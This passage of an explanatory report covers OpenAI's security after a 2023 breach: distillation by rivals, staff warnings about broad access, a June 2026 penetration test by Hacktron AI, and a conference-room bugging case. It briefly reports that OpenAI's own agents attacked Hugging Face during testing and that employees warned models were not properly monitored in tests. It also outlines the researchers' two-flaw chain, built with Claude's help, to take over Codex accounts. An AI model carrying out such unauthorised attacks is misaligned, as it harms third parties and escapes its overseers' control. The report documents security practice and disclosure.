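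These judgments concerned the models of 2024 and are of little use for assessing a theft today. The evaluator METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that by November 2026 the best public models could about half the time complete tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, compared with about one hour in March 2025. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, the generally available version of the company's strongest model now has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards.

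The Times also asked whether hiring foreign researchers made espionage easier. Matt Knight, then OpenAI's head of security, said the company needed "the best and brightest minds" and had to work out how to handle the risks. Federal and California law barred OpenAI from turning people away because of their nationality. Policy researchers also warned that excluding foreign talent could significantly slow American AI research.

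The experts RAND consulted ranked spying through insiders as their highest concern, and Aschenbrenner cited the arrest of a Chinese national accused of stealing AI code from Google. But nationality is a poor way to identify spies. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include among their examples of insiders Robert Hanssen, an American FBI agent who spied for Moscow for money. Limiting what each employee can see protects a company against spies of any nationality and limits what an outside hacker can read through one employee's account.

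### Copying without breaking in

A foreign company can also learn from an American model without stealing from its developer's internal systems. In a method called distillation, the company asks the model large numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of doing this on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

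Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI's terms forbid using it to build a competing model. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington saw it as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with US ones, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, 2026). Distillation gives a rival some of the benefit of stolen weights at much less risk. But a rival can learn little from a model's answers about how its developer trained it efficiently, so design discussions like those on OpenAI's forum would still be worth stealing.

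## Is OpenAI harder to break into now?

A hacker who got into OpenAI's internal messages today would probably learn less about its models than in 2023, because the company now restricts access to its most sensitive research. Getting in may not be much harder, though. In June 2026, three security researchers started from OpenAI's public discussion forum and reached employees' accounts in less than three days. OpenAI has since closed that route and moved many engineers onto security work, but there is little public evidence yet of how well these measures have worked.

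### What OpenAI has changed

The earliest reported changes were on the board. OpenAI announced a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, as Jackson reported. The next month, more than a year after the breach, it appointed Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the US National Security Agency, to the board and the committee. Nakasone could tell the other directors what a capable state can do to a company's network. But directors don't manage the company's servers, so his appointment shows only that the board was paying attention to security.

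OpenAI also limited what its own researchers could see and discuss. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that the company used "information tenting", where staff may discuss a sensitive project only with colleagues cleared to work on it. OpenAI had already done this while developing its reasoning model o1. The newspaper also reported that OpenAI kept some of its technology on computers with no internet connection and blocked outside connections unless someone approved them.

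Of the reported measures, tenting is the most relevant to the 2023 breach. If employees follow the rule, an intruder reading a general staff forum will find little about a tented project. Tenting and the offline computers are both in line with RAND researchers' recommendations. The protection these measures give OpenAI depends on how much of its research they cover, which outsiders don't know.

The largest reported effort came in 2026. Two people told Reuters that Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive who oversees product development, had taken charge of securing OpenAI's internal systems. One of them said that in August he reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to the work. OpenAI has since said that 25% of its "product engineers" took part in a security sprint, a short push to find and fix weaknesses, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters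 Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (2026). Production engineers usually keep systems running and product engineers build features, so it is unclear which group moved. Still, the company's statement makes a large reassignment more believable than it would be from one anonymous source alone.

A sprint can clear a backlog of flaws, but engineers introduce new ones whenever they change the code. On 2 November OpenAI announced another sprint, this time with researchers from the company Cathedral Systems. It also promised to more than quadruple its rewards for reports of critical flaws, but did not give the new amounts or say when the sprint would start.

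OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, linked the urgency to the company's own AI. In *The Defender's Window*, he wrote that an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents during testing showed that "we underestimated the real-world cyber capabilities of our AI models". He said OpenAI was investing in basic controls and using its models, including its coding agent Codex, to help secure its code.

Months earlier, two employees had emailed executives to warn that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, the Times reported in the article that Business Standard reprinted. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time, and the employees said no new security measures followed. If their account is right, executives could still put release dates ahead of security warnings three years after the breach, despite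 whatever the board had set up since.

### What employees told Reuters

Reuters published its investigation on 3 November 2026. Its five sources described warnings that went to top leaders and the board, according to AsiaOne's copy of the report. The warnings began before ChatGPT's launch, and so before the breach. Staff argued that outsiders, including foreign governments, could obtain sensitive information about OpenAI's technology relatively easily. Some came away believing that management was more focused on keeping pace with Google and Anthropic. So Leopold Aschenbrenner was not the only employee to take such a warning to the board.

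Much of the criticism was that individual employees could see too much. OpenAI stored most of its code in a single shared repository, or "monorepo". Anybody with access to the code could read the technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The sources had a similar worry about the research notes on GitHub and Slack.

Three of the five also criticized the internal tools OpenAI used to test its AI systems. Researchers sometimes changed these tools without putting the changes through regular security reviews, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI* (2026).

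OpenAI disputed the picture of a company that neglected security. Its spokesperson, Elana Widmann, said that OpenAI was one of the most targeted organizations in the world and invested heavily in defending itself against insiders, criminals and nation-states. She said its recent actions "show that programme doing its job". The company made four more specific points:

- It keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls.
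- The monorepo does not contain all of its code, or critical details of its models such as the model weights.
- It has restricted access to sensitive work, which one of Reuters' sources confirmed.
- It now reviews its internal tools regularly.

The two accounts are mostly consistent, because the sources were largely describing past practice and OpenAI was describing the present. If both are accurate, an intruder in the monorepo could not copy a model but might still learn a lot about how OpenAI builds one. OpenAI's assurance covers "much" of its most sensitive work, so the rest may not have the same protection.

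Reuters' sources were anonymous, but Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April 2026, has made a similar complaint under his own name. He wrote on X that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". The sources acknowledged that security has drawbacks. Extra controls take up engineers' time and slow research, and EconoTimes notes that comparatively open research practices help AI companies to recruit and encourage creative work. Radar Digital points out that the employees' accounts don't show that any of these weaknesses led to a leak.

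### Searching a disorderly store with AI

The monorepo was dense and complicated, which the sources thought may have deterred some attackers in the past. A thief with a copy would have had to work out which files mattered, perhaps without knowing the names staff gave their projects, which would have made keyword search less useful.

An AI agent can start from a plain question, such as how a company prepares its training data. It searches for likely terms, reads the files it finds, picks up project names from them and searches again. Several agents can divide the material and work in parallel. Poorly organized material slows them much less than it slows a person, and the method works on chat messages as well as code. If the 2023 hacker copied the whole employee forum, they could search it far more thoroughly now than in 2023, although many of its ideas would be out of date.

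Companies also give such tools to their own staff, and an intruder who takes over an employee's account may be able to have an agent do the searching from inside the company. Limits on what each employee can access, and on what an agent can read on their behalf, therefore matter more than they used to. The company can, however, record the questions people ask and look for strange ones.

### Three days from a public forum to the code

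Harsh Jaiswal, Mohan Pedhapati and Rahul Maini, researchers at the startup Hacktron AI, broke into OpenAI's systems in June 2026. They combined two flaws, spent less than $3,000 on AI usage and received a $6,500 reward, according to *Indian Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude To Breach OpenAI Systems* (Kanchwala, 2026).

They started at OpenAI's community forum, a public website where customers and developers discuss its products. One flaw was in the forum software, which OpenAI gets from another company, Discourse. The other was in OpenAI's own login system and let access to the forum carry over to other services. Hacktron said this let it take over the ChatGPT and Codex accounts of forum members, including OpenAI employees (Antipov, 2026, *Claude помог взломать OpenAI за 72 часа*, a Russian article on Hacktron's published account).

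One employee had connected Codex to OpenAI's GitHub. The researchers had Codex propose a harmless change to the company's private monorepo, which proved that they could reach it, but they chose not to read the code there. They did this less than 72 hours after they began studying the route, then stopped and reported what they had found.

Anthropic's Claude did much of the difficult technical work. An older version, Claude Opus 4.8, could not produce a reliable attack on the forum, but Claude Opus 5 built a working one in about three hours. The researchers still chose the target and directed the work.

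RAND describes an OC2 attacker as a lone professional with several weeks and a budget of up to $10,000. Hacktron's work took three people three days, or nine working days in total, which is within that time limit. Its AI bill was also within the budget, but that leaves out the three people's pay. At an assumed $1,000 a day each, the total would be about $12,000, slightly above the OC2 limit.

The researchers' skill matters more than the exact sum. They find security flaws for a living, and an amateur with the same AI subscription might not have known where to look or how to connect the two flaws. Based on the test, an attacker at roughly OC2, with far fewer resources than a state-backed group, could use this route. The test doesn't show that the same attacker could have reached the restricted repositories or the model weights.

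Hacktron did not say that it had read any internal messages. Antipov describes Slack and email as places an attacker might have gone next, depending on what each employee had connected to their account. Nothing links this route to the 2023 breach, and the public community forum is separate from the employee forum.

OpenAI fixed its part of the problem within a day. It then limited what a forum login could do elsewhere, cancelled the affected logins and ended the sessions that relied on them. The reward was for the flaw in OpenAI's login system, because the company's bounty rules did not cover testing the forum. But the forum was the way in, and an attacker would not have followed those rules.

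The researchers who told the Times that they could view employees' internal messages described a slower response. They had also found flaws that could expose OpenAI's code and ChatGPT users' chat logs, and they said the company at first disregarded their reports. OpenAI replied that it was committed to safety and acted promptly on reported problems, according to an AI-generated summary in The Straits Times' copy of the article. Its quick repair after the Hacktron report supports that reply in one case, but is little evidence of how it handles reports without such a dramatic demonstration.

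### The recorder in the executive conference room

Stronger logins would not have stopped the next incident. On 13 October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had found a "sophisticated recording device" in its offices and had asked its own AI models to identify it, according to *OpenAI Says It Found A 'Sophisticated Recording Device' Hidden In Its Offices* (Bonifacic, 2026). Four days earlier, federal agents had arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer at the company. He joined OpenAI in 2025 and previously worked at Meta, according to the LinkedIn profile cited in *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (Combs, 2026).

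Prosecutors charged Alfozan with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept spoken conversations. They say the recorder was found on 30 September in a USB port of a television in an executive conference room. They also say his personal computer held hundreds of audio files, including dozens from meetings or conversations at OpenAI throughout September, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026), which relays CNBC's reporting. Many of these include discussions of what prosecutors say "may be trade secrets".

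Investigators also found AI-generated transcripts that Alfozan had sorted by date and content, according to Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026). That article says security footage showed him planting the device on 5 October, five days after it was reportedly found. Reuters says the footage from that day shows a man looking behind the television where the device had been, which fits the other dates better.

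The court filings describe extensive Saudi contacts. Prosecutors allege that Alfozan frequently exchanged WhatsApp messages with a member of the Saudi royal family who was recruiting him for a new AI venture in the kingdom. "Saudi needs you more then [sic] the US!" the royal wrote in May 2026, and Alfozan allegedly replied "100", meaning he agreed. He was also in contact with officials at the Saudi communications ministry. According to a filing, he used an AI tool meant for OpenAI employees to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and learn which executives were likely to meet Saudi ministers.

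Despite these allegations, prosecutors have not charged him with stealing trade secrets or acting as a foreign agent. His lawyer, David Rizk, argued in a motion for his release that prosecutors had admitted finding "no new evidence" for either theory. Prosecutors replied that the motion wrongly assumed their investigation was complete. Contact with a foreign government about a job is not proof of spying for it, and the reported allegations don't establish that anyone in Saudi Arabia received a recording.

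If the main accusation is true, an employee recorded executives for up to a month before the company noticed. Tenting can keep a researcher out of a project's files, but it doesn't stop a microphone from recording executives as they discuss the project. OpenAI did find the device, though, and federal agents made an arrest nine days later. After the 2023 breach, the company did not contact law enforcement. Reuters' sources described weak controls, but Radar Digital cautions that nobody has shown they caused this incident.

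The case also doesn't show how well OpenAI would hold up against a state determined to get in. Prosecutors have not charged that a government directed the recording, and even if one did, a major intelligence service could attempt far more than bugging one conference room. The suspected Chinese phishing attack that OpenAI blocked in 2024 is better evidence that its defenses can stop a state-linked group, but it was a single attempt.

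Magistrate Judge Alex Tse at first ordered Alfozan held as a flight risk. Prosecutors had pointed to the Saudi consulate's offer to help fund his bail, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026). On 24 November, Tse agreed to release him on a $1 million bond, saying there was insufficient evidence that he was spying for the Saudi government, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. Alfozan was to pay half of the bond, and three longtime friends were to guarantee the rest, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026).

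The next day, the Justice Department asked the court to revoke his release. He was free on bond when that request was due to be heard on 3 December, and his lawyer said he had complied with every condition. Jury selection is due to begin on 20 January 2027.
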